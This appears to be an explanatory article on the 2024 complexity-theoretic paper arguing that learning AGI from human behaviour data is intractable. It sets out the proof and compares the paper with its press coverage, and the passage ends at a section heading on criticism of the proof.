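# How the press presented the 2024 paper by Antonina Kolokolova and co-authors on the infeasibility of AGI

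## What does the paper claim, and whom is it arguing against?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-like or human-level cognition across all domains. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical proof that learning such a system from data on human behaviour would take an unrealistic amount of time. Van Rooij and colleagues use the proof to argue against the forecast that AGI is inevitable and close, and against scientists who treat AI systems as models of the human mind. The peer-reviewed article appeared online in *Computational Brain & Behavior* on 27 September 2024, and Radboud University in the Netherlands publicised it with a press release.

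The six authors come from several disciplines. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud, and Federico Adolfi works at a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt. Ronald de Haan works at the University of Amsterdam's institute for logic, and Patricia Rich is in the philosophy department at Bayreuth. Antonina Kolokolova is in the computer science department of Memorial University of Newfoundland, Canada. She works on computational complexity theory, the study of how quickly the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

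The authors distinguish between the many meanings of "AI". One meaning they want to keep is the old use of computational concepts to build theories of the mind. They argue against what they call AI-as-engineering, the project of creating AGI through machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. They cite several promoters of machine learning as a "royal road to AGI": OpenAI, DeepMind and the Microsoft researchers who reported "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4 in 2023. They say that large technology companies now dominate the way people talk about AI, and that more theoretical perspectives get overlooked.

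The proof concerns systems that would be "general" in the sense that they could bring any belief to bear on any new problem. Humans have this ability, and it is what makes their cognition so hard to model. A chess program works with a fixed board and a small set of rules, but a human player can also wonder why the opponent has angrily left the room, and can later use the scene in a novel.

The paper also argues against fellow cognitive scientists who have begun to use AI systems as candidate models of human cognition, and against psychologists who have proposed them as substitutes for human participants in experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues think this practice is damaging the science of the mind, and the "reclaiming" in their title is their proposed remedy.

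### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

The authors accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, or at least that scientists can understand it as one. If that is right, a program that behaves as people do must exist, because human brains already run it. The authors deny only that anyone can find such a program in a reasonable time. They borrow the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

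The gap between the two can be wide. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about 37 years for n = 60 and about 40 trillion years for n = 100, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps, since a machine a thousand times as fast can only handle problems about ten units larger in the same time. A method that needs n³ steps would solve a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second on the first computer.

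Complexity theorists therefore usually call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. They call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle but not in polynomial time. Small cases of an intractable problem may still be easy, but large ones need more resources than anyone has.

The paper's formal result is that building AGI from data is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. So if even one problem in NP has no fast method, every NP-hard problem is intractable. Almost all specialists assume that NP contains such a problem, but nobody has proved it. The best-known form of this assumption is P ≠ NP. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues needs a somewhat stronger form, NP ⊄ BPP, which means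 that some problem in NP cannot be solved by any polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices and has a small, bounded chance of error.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

To make "building AGI from data" precise enough for a proof, the authors imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant detail or sampling bias, whereas real engineers mostly train on material scraped from the internet, without knowing who produced it or in what circumstances. She can use any learning method at no cost, including methods not yet invented. A program that does the job is certain to exist, and its size is limited only by her available memory, K, which she can increase by buying more.

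She also faces a very low bar for success. Her program has to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than a random guess would, and her method has to produce such a program only some of the time. Kolokolova and her co-authors set the bar low on purpose. They reason that if the task is intractable for Dr. Ingenia, the messier task facing her real counterparts must be at least as hard, so the proof gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

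The formal problem is called AI-by-Learning. Given an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, the task is to find a program of length at most K, for an algorithm A, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

for situations s that come at random from D. The symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Complexity of the situations: the number of bits it takes to describe one |
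| s | A situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones |
| D | The distribution: the probabilities with which pairs of situation and behaviour occur |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours, also written as strings of bits |
| Bₛ | The behaviours that people may display in situation s |
| A(s) | The behaviour that the algorithm A produces in situation s |
| K | The largest program size that fits in Dr. Ingenia's memory |
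| \|Bₛ\| / \|B\| | Chance level: how often a random guess would be human-like |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A has to beat chance |
| δ(n) | The probability with which the learning method has to find such an A |

Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be "non-negligible", which means that they may shrink as situations get more complex, but for some fixed d they must stay at or above 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, people might show eight of them in any given situation, and n is 100. A random guess is human-like 0.78% of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n², Dr. Ingenia succeeds if her program is human-like 0.79% of the time, and her method may fail to find such a program in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts.

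Two further conditions apply to the programs she searches through. Her programming language must be rich enough to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines, which excludes trivial candidates. The authors also assume that every candidate program runs in polynomial time. Any difficulty in AI-by-Learning therefore comes from finding the program, not from running it, and the result holds even if all human thinking takes little computation.

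### The proof

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. They use a standard technique of complexity theory, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also yield a fast method for another problem already known to be hard.

That other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It concerns strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver can sample labelled strings from a distribution, is given a size limit k, and must decide which of two extreme cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of size at most k always predicts the label correctly, or no program within that limit, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n) above. For large n, that bound is almost exactly one half, the success rate of a coin toss. The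 authors concede that the problem is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human cognition, but they need it only for the proof.

Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* showed that telling perfect performance from coin-tossing is NP-hard, which answered a question that had been open for about three decades. The difficulty comes from the limit on the program's size. In the cases Hirahara constructs, the standard method for solving a system of linear equations easily finds some rule that fits the data, but deciding whether a short program could do the same is NP-hard. The proof relies on randomised reductions, which use random choices to translate one problem into another. This is another reason the assumption behind the Ingenia Theorem has to cover randomised methods.

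The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and present it to M as if it were data about people. The strings play the part of situations, the labels 0 and 1 are the only two behaviours, and K equals k.
3. M returns a program. Test it on fresh samples and count how often it gives the right label.
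4. Repeat this many times, though only polynomially many, and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program does clearly better than one half, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

The answer is right with high probability in both cases. If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a non-negligible chance of finding a better-than-chance program, and enough repetition makes success nearly certain. For example, if each run succeeds 1 time in 100, the chance that a thousand independent runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no short program beats a coin toss, M cannot return one, however often it runs. Every step takes polynomial time, so the procedure would be a fast randomised solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result rules that out, assuming NP ⊄ BPP, so M cannot exist.

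In the second step, M receives data that need not resemble human behaviour at all. The appendix therefore defines M as a method that works "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy (2024) bases an objection to the proof on this condition in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

### From the theorem to real AI systems

Van Rooij and colleagues first conclude that it is "false and misleading" to claim that AGI is inevitable within the foreseeable future. They argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable is claiming that a search through possible programs is bound to succeed in practice. Supporting that claim would require a procedure that provably finds the right program in a realistic amount of time, and the Ingenia Theorem rules out any such procedure.

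They are a little more guarded about actual systems. They write that a system engineers make "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind. This doesn't rule out such a system in principle, and they allow that engineers may solve the learning problem for trivially simple situations. The theorem is also compatible with success on narrow tasks. In a later paper, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest grant that AI systems may mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks. But they summarize the 2024 result more bluntly than the original did, saying that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning.

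The authors anticipate the objection that existing systems already seem quite human. They answer that every real system comes either from a fast procedure or from a slow one that somebody cut short, so it cannot have solved an intractable problem and must go wrong in exponentially many situations. People miss the errors, they argue, because the tests are too lenient. Researchers report a human-like ability, then others test it more rigorously and the likeness disappears. The authors expect this cycle to continue for as long as the field ignores the theorem. They add that abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models often turn out to result from the researcher's choice of measure.

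They extend the conclusion to language, reasoning, perception and other large parts of the mind, arguing that each is also open-ended and has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also don't think engineers could get around the theorem by building a mind in pieces. If making the pieces and joining them were both feasible, the two steps together would be a feasible way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

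### Makeism, decoys and the use of AI as theory

The second half of the paper shifts from AI companies to cognitive science. It argues against a belief for which the authors coined the word "makeism". Makeists believe that people can build cognition and that building it is enough to explain it. Some also believe that nobody can explain cognition without building it.

Van Rooij and colleagues trace the belief to the early decades of AI. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and create", and predicted that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In a book from the late 1970s, the AI researcher Wendy Lehnert asked what experiment could possibly reveal how people answer a question as simple as "What's your name?" She recommended writing a program instead, because writing one reveals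 where the theory behind it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that experiments have limits and that a model's failures are instructive, but they reject the assumption that researchers can actually program human cognition into a computer. Without that assumption, makeism becomes a research programme that cannot succeed, and they find it unsurprising that the early enthusiasm faded.

They think the same belief has returned with machine learning, and that it is more dangerous now because the products are much more convincing. They call these products decoys, meaning systems that look human-like without capturing human cognition. A psychologist who studies a decoy instead of a person learns about the decoy, and a theorist who treats it as a model of the mind comes to understand the mind less well.

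Van Rooij and Guest argue that accurate predictions would not make such a model an explanation. They compare it to a tide table, which gives the height of the sea at a given hour quite precisely but doesn't explain why the sea rises. People predicted tides long before they could explain them by the moon's pull. Van Rooij and Guest also argue that it is not enough for a model's inner workings to correlate with brain recordings, since parts of a digital clock would correlate with parts of an analogue one even though the two work quite differently.

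The authors want to keep AI in the older sense, as a source of concepts, formal models, proofs and simulations for people who build theories. Theorists can use these tools to describe a mental capacity as a problem the mind solves, without specifying how it solves it. Their example is sorting a list. Many procedures produce the same sorted list, and brains, computers or even water pipes could carry out any of them, so observing the result does not reveal the procedure. Behaviour alone therefore leaves a theorist with an enormous number of candidate explanations.

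Complexity theory can help rule out candidate theories of the mind. If a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, it is wrong somewhere, and its author has to look for the smallest change that makes the problem tractable while keeping the original idea. Researchers can still use computer simulations as a kind of thought experiment, to show that a proposed mechanism could produce a certain effect, as long as they don't mistake the simulation for the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues admit that this approach will seem "excruciatingly slow" beside the apparent pace of machine learning. They see no way to speed it up, because they think explaining minds can't be automated any more than creating them can.

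## How did the paper reach the public?

The paper was freely available for more than a year before any press release. Van Rooij and colleagues posted it on 1 August 2023 on PsyArXiv, a website where psychologists share manuscripts before peer review. They last edited the record on 20 June 2024, and at some later date the page showed 22,140 views and 6,243 downloads.

Word of the preprint spread through personal websites and social media. On 23 August 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, shared it on his notes site, quoting one sentence in which van Rooij and colleagues say they have shown that remaking human-like minds is intractable "even under highly idealised conditions". Three days later van Rooij summarised the paper in a thread on X. A blogger later recommended the thread and picked out the claim that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

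Van Rooij also presented the work to fellow specialists before it appeared in a journal. She gave a keynote lecture at Tilburg University on the afternoon of 21 July 2024, according to the Society for Mathematical Psychology's *MathPsych / ICCM 2024 Archive* (2024). The lecture was part of the society's annual meeting, held jointly with a conference on cognitive modelling. The organisers expected about 200 other talks on mathematical and computational theories of cognition. The society's published abstract for her lecture repeats the preprint's abstract, then lists her five co-authors, including Kolokolova.

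That abstract is mostly about cognitive science. The authors begin with the idea that cognition is a form of computation, give the proof one sentence, and then argue that current AI is worsening scientists' understanding of the mind. They criticise the AI field for treating human-level systems as a "short-term inevitability", but they don't use the term AGI or name any company. Radboud featured the term and company names prominently when it presented the paper to the public.

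### The Radboud press release

Radboud University published its press release, "Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable", on Sunday 29 September 2024. The release describes the findings as published "today", although the paper had gone online two days earlier. ScienceBlog published the same text with only the headline changed, to *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*.

The release starts by saying that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large technology companies think AI will inevitably surpass the human brain. It then says the researchers have "new proof" that such claims are overblown and unlikely ever to come true.

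The release quotes only two of the six authors, van Rooij and Guest, who both work at Radboud. Van Rooij says that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible". She acknowledges the argument that AGI is possible in principle and only a matter of time, but replies that this isn't enough to make it doable. She calls pursuing it "a fool's errand, and a waste of humanity's resources".

Guest then describes the paper's thought experiment, without mentioning Dr. Ingenia. She says that even with perfect data and the best possible learning methods, "there is no conceivable method of achieving what big tech companies promise".

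To explain why cognition is so hard to reproduce, van Rooij gives the example of a conversation. A speaker may suddenly need a remark from fifteen minutes ago or last year, or something another person explained half a lifetime earlier. People recall such knowledge effortlessly, and any piece of it might turn out to matter. This is an everyday example of the paper's point that human thinkers can apply any belief to any new problem. Guest adds that there will "never be enough computing power" to do the same through machine learning, because humanity would run out of natural resources long before it got close.

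The release ends with advice for the public. Van Rooij thinks people overestimate computers and vastly underestimate human cognition, and she wants to help them develop "critical AI literacy", meaning the ability to judge whether technology companies' claims are feasible. She compares these claims to an advertisement for a machine that creates world peace at the press of a button. People would distrust that company, she says, and she asks why they so quickly believe firms that are out for profit. Readers could follow this advice without knowing anything about the theorem, and it would still be sensible if the theorem were wrong.

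The release doesn't name Kolokolova, Adolfi, de Haan or Rich. It describes the team only as researchers from Radboud, Aarhus, Bristol, Amsterdam, Memorial University of Newfoundland and Bayreuth, whose fields include computer science. It doesn't mention that one of them specialises in the branch of mathematics behind the proof. Van Rooij's own announcement on the social network Mastodon had the same focus. She posted the opening lines of the release and linked to two accounts, hers and Guest's.

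### How news sites used the release

ScienceBlog changed only the headline of the university's press release and added no comment from anyone outside the project. Below the article, the site asks readers to donate to "independent science reporting", although the university wrote the article.

The Dutch IT trade site Computable ran its version on Monday 30 September, with the headline that AI will never be smarter than people. Its editors wrote a new opening paragraph, in which technology companies claim that AI will soon overtake the human brain and a group of scientists considers this nonsense ("nonsens"). They also moved the point about computing power to the top and attributed it to the whole group instead of to Guest. The rest follows the release almost sentence by sentence. The editors rendered "fool's errand" as "kansloze onderneming" (hopeless undertaking) and the waste of "humanity's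 resources" as a waste of raw materials and energy sources.

The Dutch article is more informative than the English text. It gives the paper's title, which the body of the release omits, and has "Newfoundland" as a subheading above the list of universities. It still doesn't name Kolokolova. Computable also published the article in its Belgian edition, with subheadings that follow the release more closely. Neither edition quotes an outside expert. On the Dutch page, only readers in the comments disagree with van Rooij and Guest.

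Smaller sites also reused the release. In October 2024 a blog reworded it as "Experts Warn Against Overestimating Development Potential", a milder headline than those of ScienceBlog and Computable. FSNews365's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) has a subheading about "The Impossibility of Human-Level Cognition", which leaves out the original word "artificial". Somebody also posted the release to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where *AGI is far from inevitable* drew 257 comments.

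There seems to have been very little independent reporting. No Dutch, Canadian or international newspaper or broadcaster appears to have asked an outside complexity theorist about the proof or interviewed the four authors whom the release leaves out. The news items all go back to one text from one university, and nearly every quotation in them comes from van Rooij or Guest, so they can't count as separate confirmation of the result. Computable published its version the day after the release, which left little time to find a specialist and have them read a technical appendix.

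### Later talks and campaigns

Van Rooij continued to present the paper to academic audiences after its publication. The Interacting Minds Centre's *Talk by Prof. Iris van Rooij* announces a lecture at Aarhus University, where she is a guest professor, and again uses the preprint's abstract. Researchers who read the abstracts therefore saw the work presented as an argument about the science of the mind, while readers of the news items saw it presented as a forecast about AGI.

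The Aarhus announcement also mentions that van Rooij's research group leads an initiative on critical AI literacy. The 2024 press release had ended with that phrase, and it became the theme of much of her and Guest's later work, which turned increasingly to the use of AI at universities. *The genie is out of the bottle*, an article in Radboud's campus magazine Voxweb, describes van Rooij as a long-standing public critic of AI "hype" who is dismayed that students and staff have embraced AI. It also quotes Nicolo de Groot, a physics professor who uses AI to develop exams and says that PhD candidates improve their English with ChatGPT.

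A later press release from Radboud University has a section headed "AI is not inevitable", about universities that adopt AI without proper debate or consent. In 2024 the authors had denied that AGI was bound to arrive, but here van Rooij was objecting to the idea that universities had to accept existing products. She also warned that industry funding of AI research could distort scientific knowledge. These arguments don't depend on the Ingenia Theorem, since a university might have good reasons to adopt or refuse a chatbot whether or not AGI is feasible.

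Guest and van Rooij applied the same programme to their own field in *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, a preprint from October 2025. They warn psychologists against letting AI products replace participants in experiments or take over programming, writing and theorising. They also reject the idea that a person's interactions with a machine could be equivalent to those between a client and a therapist, or between friends.

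By early 2026 the campaign included a summer school called "Critical AI Literacies for Resisting and Reclaiming". The notes to a March podcast episode on Audible (2026) link to the summer school and to a position paper against the uncritical adoption of AI in academia. Eighteen people signed the position paper, including Guest, van Rooij and de Haan, but not Kolokolova.

Kolokolova appears to have made no public statement about the 2024 paper. An obvious occasion for one was a public lecture about AGI in March 2026, held at a pub in St. John's, where she works. The speakers were Arthur Sullivan, a philosopher at her university, and Dylan White, who leads AI strategy in the office of the province's chief information officer. In *Is artificial general intelligence imminent?*, a report on the lecture for the local news site Kicker, Sproule writes that White cited a recent *Nature* article whose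 authors claim that AGI already exists. Sproule adds that others consider AGI "an entirely unachievable goal", but doesn't say who they are and mentions neither Kolokolova nor the paper.

### The 2026 article and its press release

The theorem returned to the news in June 2026 as part of an argument aimed at psychologists. Van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* online on 16 June in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, a journal of the Association for Psychological Science. The eight-page paper closes a special issue on human and machine minds.

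Van Rooij and Guest warn of three traps: mistaking AI systems for minds, mistaking them for theories of the mind, and believing that AI could automate cognitive science. They use the 2024 result to argue against all three. They also argue that a model of how people perform a laboratory task is not yet a theory of a capacity such as reasoning or communication, because tasks don't correspond simply to capacities and a model that works in a laboratory may not scale to real situations. They think psychologists are especially open to promises of automation because many lack training in building theories, and because the field responded mainly with stricter statistical procedures when it found that many published results could not be reproduced (the replication crisis).

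The article went through peer review, and several of its claims are weaker in the journal version than in the preprint that van Rooij and Guest had posted.

| Subject | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI systems can resemble people | They "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way" | They "cannot realistically approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable domain-general way" |
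| Whether machine learning will yield a tractable theory of a broad mental capacity | It will not | There is "no good reason to believe" that it will |
| People who call their AI system a theory of cognition | They are overstating its scope | They are "more likely than not overstating" it |

The changes in the first row matter most here. "Cannot possibly" sounds like a denial that such systems could exist, which the 2024 paper had explicitly avoided. "Realistically" restores the paper's distinction between what is possible and what is feasible, and "domain-general" leaves room for AI systems that match people reliably on narrow tasks. In the caption to a new figure, van Rooij and Guest also limit the claim to "the foreseeable future". They thank the editor, Robert Goldstone, and an anonymous reviewer for their feedback, without saying which changes it led to. The revision keeps the sentence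 about the sun dying out before anyone creates AGI.

Radboud University issued a press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, on the day the article appeared, and its wording is closer to the preprint's. In it, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", and that even if companies keep spending astronomical resources on training, they "won't even be able to get close". Guest says that AI can "never meaningfully replicate human cognition". These quotations do not include the words "realistically" or "domain-general". Van Rooij attributes her claim to "our previous research", but the release does not describe the proof or its assumptions.

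This release, unlike the 2024 one, covers the authors' case against using AI as a model of the mind. Van Rooij explains what a decoy is, and Guest uses the comparison with tide tables to show why prediction isn't explanation. Radboud University also distributed the text through EurekAlert, a service that passes press releases to journalists.

*What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*, the Association for Psychological Science's overview of the special issue, instead summarises the article as a warning about combining two fields with shaky foundations, without mentioning human-level AI. It also includes a more favourable view of the technology from Judith Fan, a psychologist at Stanford University, who recommends generative AI as a tool for studying how people create pictures, stories and music.

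## How closely do the press release and headlines match the paper?

In the September 2024 press release, van Rooij and Guest attack the same forecast as in the paper, that AGI is inevitable. The release is milder on this point. Van Rooij and colleagues call the forecast "false and misleading" in the paper, whereas the press office wrote only that the technology companies' claims are "overblown". Someone who thinks AGI is probable could accept the release's title, "AGI is far from inevitable". Even Guerzhoy, who rejects the proof, agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

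The body of the release is less cautious than its title, and other outlets' headlines were less cautious still. ScienceBlog reprinted the release under the headline "Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever". Computable (2024) stated in its headline that AI will never be smarter than people. The table compares the paper with the release itself.

| Subject | Paper | Press release |
|---|---|---|
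| Whether AGI is possible | "possible in principle but provably infeasible" | "impossible" (van Rooij) |
| Time span | "within the next few decades or so" | "unlikely to ever come to fruition" (press office) |
| Kind of system | One with "human(-like or -level) cognition" | AI that will "surpass the human brain" (press office, on the companies' forecast) |
| Route to AGI | Learning from samples of human behaviour, by "any means or methods" | "no conceivable method" (Guest) |
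| What would run out | "time and number of samples" | "natural resources" (Guest) |

### "Impossible"

The press office put the release's strongest word, "impossible", in quotation marks and attributed it to co-author van Rooij, so ScienceBlog's headline writer did not invent it. The word is a fair summary of the paper if it has its everyday meaning, that nobody will manage to do something. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that remaking a human mind is infeasible in practice, and van Rooij says in the release that AGI being possible in principle doesn't make it doable.

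But she introduces the idea that AGI is possible in principle with "some argue", as if only her opponents believed it. In the paper, the authors assume it themselves, since they guarantee Dr. Ingenia that a suitable program exists. Readers of the release can't tell that the authors accept this idea, and readers of ScienceBlog's headline would probably assume that the authors deny it.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe argue from the mathematics of complex systems that no machine could rival a human mind, or even a crow's. A University at Buffalo news item quotes Smith calling AGI "beyond the boundary of what is even in principle achievable". If he is right, the program Dr. Ingenia is searching for doesn't exist.

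Readers of the release could easily take the two positions for one. When De Martin (2024), in *Don't believe the hype*, shared a link to the release on an Italian mailing list on 30 September, a reply nine minutes later recommended Smith and Landgrebe's book as along the same lines. The paper and the book make similar forecasts, but they start from incompatible views of what a mind is.

### "Ever" and "never"

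When van Rooij and colleagues write about real AI systems, they usually add a time limit, such as "in the short-run" or "within the foreseeable future". The release has no such limit. The press office wrote that the companies' claims are "unlikely to ever come to fruition", and Guest says there will "never" be enough computing power. ScienceBlog's headline combines van Rooij's "impossible" with the press office's "ever" and drops "unlikely". Computable kept the hedge in its article, writing that the claims will "probably never" come true ("waarschijnlijk nooit"), but left it out of the headline.

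Still, "never" is close to what the authors believe. A theorem applies to the future as well as the present, and they write that no tractable method for Dr. Ingenia's problem "exists or can exist". They also write that AI will remain "off by light-years" however much it improves.

If the computation needed for learning grows exponentially, waiting for faster computers would not help much either. Suppose it doubles with each extra bit in the description of a situation, and computers double in speed every two years. After fifty years, engineers could handle descriptions 25 bits longer, or about three characters of text. By 2026, van Rooij and Guest were themselves writing that the sun would die out first.

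The missing "unlikely" matters more. When van Rooij and colleagues discuss real systems, they say that anything engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be like a human mind. That leaves a remote chance of success, which the headline "impossible — ever" rules out.

### "Smarter than people"

The Ingenia Theorem is about behaving like people, not outperforming them. In the formal problem, a program gets credit for a behaviour only if a person might have shown it in the same situation. A chess program that finds a brilliant move no human would play gets no credit for it. A system could therefore outperform people at many tasks and still fail Dr. Ingenia's test.

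One reader of Computable's article brought up AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. The reader wrote that after four hours of practice it convincingly beat Stockfish, long the strongest program, partly in ways that people find hard to understand. This is a reasonable objection to the headline, but not to the paper. Van Rooij and colleagues use chess as an example of a narrow task that a program can handle, and AlphaZero's strangest moves are the ones that would count as failures under their definition.

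The confusion starts in the first line of the release, "Will AI soon surpass the human brain?" The press office attributed this prediction to employees of technology companies, then answered it with a result about systems that behave like people. Computable reported that the employees expect AI to become smarter ("slimmer") than people, and denied this in its headline. The Dutch wording may have come from Radboud rather than Computable.

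The paper also encourages the mix-up by treating "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly interchangeable, although a system could diagnose illnesses as accurately as a doctor while making quite different mistakes. A machine better than people at everything would arguably also be better at imitating them, so ruling out the imitator may rule out the superior machine too, but the proof doesn't include this step.

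### AGI by any route

In the release, van Rooij calls AGI "impossible" without saying how engineers would try to build it. Guest mentions machine learning twice, but neither headline mentions it.

The theorem covers a narrower case, in which Dr. Ingenia has to produce a program from samples of what people do in various situations. An engineer who scanned a brain in great detail and simulated it would have information that such samples don't contain. So would a programmer who worked by hand from a correct theory of the mind. The formal problem doesn't describe either project, though both might be hopeless for other reasons.

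Even so, it would be unfair to blame the press for this exaggeration. In the abstract, van Rooij and colleagues write that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable", without mentioning learning or data. Later they let Dr. Ingenia use "any means or methods", including methods beyond machine learning. Near the end they write that there is no way to automate the creation of minds. A press officer who relied on these passages would naturally conclude that the result covers every route to AGI.

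"Any means or methods" could also mean only that Dr. Ingenia may process her samples however she likes. This reading fits the formal definition better, but readers have to go back to the definition to see that. Journalists were not the only ones to use the word "impossible". Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, used it in the title of his critique, but he specified the method by referring to proofs that AGI "Using Machine Learning is Impossible".

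### Running out of natural resources

Guest says in the release that humanity would "run out of natural resources" long before it got close to AGI. In the paper, the resources that grow to astronomical amounts are "time and number of samples". Translating these into natural resources is reasonable enough, because every step of a computation uses some energy. But the theorem doesn't provide the figures needed to predict that the world's supplies would run out. NP-hardness concerns how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and doesn't establish the size at which they would exceed what is available.

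Van Rooij's example of a conversation that draws on old memories probably comes from the paper's Box 1, which illustrates how the required resources grow. The paper cites a study of how fast people talk in conversation and several experiments on how badly people judge exponential growth.

The example explains only half of the argument, though: human situations are complex, so n is large. It doesn't show that the computation needed for learning rises steeply with n, and many problems don't require steeply more computation as they grow. The number of possible orders for a list of 1,000 names has more than 2,500 digits, yet a laptop sorts the list almost instantly. The theorem is supposed to show that learning to behave like a person is harder than this. Without it, readers of the release have to trust the authors on that point.

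Van Rooij also goes beyond the paper when she calls the pursuit of AGI "a waste of humanity's resources". In the paper, she and her co-authors call it a theoretical dead end for cognitive science. Companies that pursue an unreachable goal might still develop useful products, and the paper does not rule out AI that is good at narrow tasks. No result about computational complexity can settle whether those products justify the expense.

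### What the release left out

The release doesn't contain the words "intractable", "NP-hard" or "theorem". The press office wrote that the researchers have "new proof", but didn't mention mathematics, so most people would take this to mean new evidence. Guest then describes the thought experiment and its conclusion without connecting them.

The release drew 162 points (roughly, upvotes) on Hacker News. In the thread there, *AGI is far from inevitable*, one commenter quoted the sentence about cognition being "incredibly hard to replicate" as the whole argument and added that "no other more substantial arguments were given". The paper does give more substantial arguments, but the release includes almost none of them.

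The release also omits that Dr. Ingenia's program only has to be human-like slightly more often than a random guess, although Guest does mention the perfect data and the ideal learning methods. This low requirement is the most surprising part of the result, and it takes one sentence to explain. Mentioning it might also have made readers suspicious, since existing chatbots seem to do much better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues spend several paragraphs of the paper trying to explain that impression away.

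The release also omits the unproved assumption behind the theorem, but this does less harm, since nearly all specialists accept the assumption and the paper's abstract leaves it out too. A careful press officer might have mentioned it, but few readers would have changed their minds.

The release's most serious omission is the criticism of cognitive science that gives the paper its title and fills its second half. The release only hints at this criticism, as in a warning that hype may lead to misunderstandings about people as well as machines. It also presents cognitive science as the authority that can judge AI companies' claims, whereas the paper largely criticizes cognitive scientists for being too impressed by those companies' products. Someone who read only the release could easily conclude that the authors simply oppose AI.

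### How readers understood it

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AGI is possible in principle, but several people on Hacker News defended that possibility as if the paper denied it. One wrote that human-level cognition can't be impossible, because people are machines that follow the laws of physics. Another pointed out that the human genome has only about three billion base pairs, few of which encode the design of the brain, and concluded that copying the brain's abilities in silicon is just a matter of time.

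Two other commenters came close to the paper's real argument, apparently without realizing it. The first cited the universal approximation theorem, which roughly guarantees that a large enough neural network can approximate any function. The second replied that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not how to construct it. Van Rooij and colleagues likewise distinguish between a program that exists and one that engineers can find.

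Some readers lost patience with the paper before they reached the proof. One dismissed it as "a social sciences paper dressed up with numbers" because an early passage links some uses of the term "AI" to white supremacy and to the replacement of women. The passage belongs to a survey of what the term can mean, and the proof doesn't depend on it. Van Rooij and colleagues say in their conclusion that others have covered the social problems around AI and that their own subject is different. The press office left the passage out and criticised only hype and the profit motive.

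On a smaller forum, a reader accused other commenters of grossly misrepresenting the study. The reader said the authors do not rule out AGI in general and claim only that no known technique will produce it in the near future. This restores the time limit that the release had dropped, but it understates the paper's claim, which also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. The reader called the result a hard proof, but only about known methods, and wrote that work on AGI could not begin without some other breakthrough, perhaps in quantum computing.

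The most accurate short summary came from Thaller (2024), who went to the paper instead of the release. On 4 November 2024, in *AI and ML*, Thaller recommended the paper to Humanist, an email discussion group for the digital humanities. Thaller first wrote that the proof shows it to be "inherently impossible" to base AGI on machine learning, then immediately corrected this to "not impossible" and quoted the paper's phrase about NP-hardness. These two sentences include the technical term and the restriction of the claim to machine learning, both of which the headlines lack. Thaller admitted to not being particularly comfortable with complexity theory, but could find no fault in the proof.

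## Does the proof hold, and did the criticism reach the public?

The most detailed criticism of the proof came about six weeks after the press release, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* by Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof works on one reading of the problem, but argues that on this reading the problem has no special connection to human behaviour. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published the critique in 2026.

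### Two meanings of D

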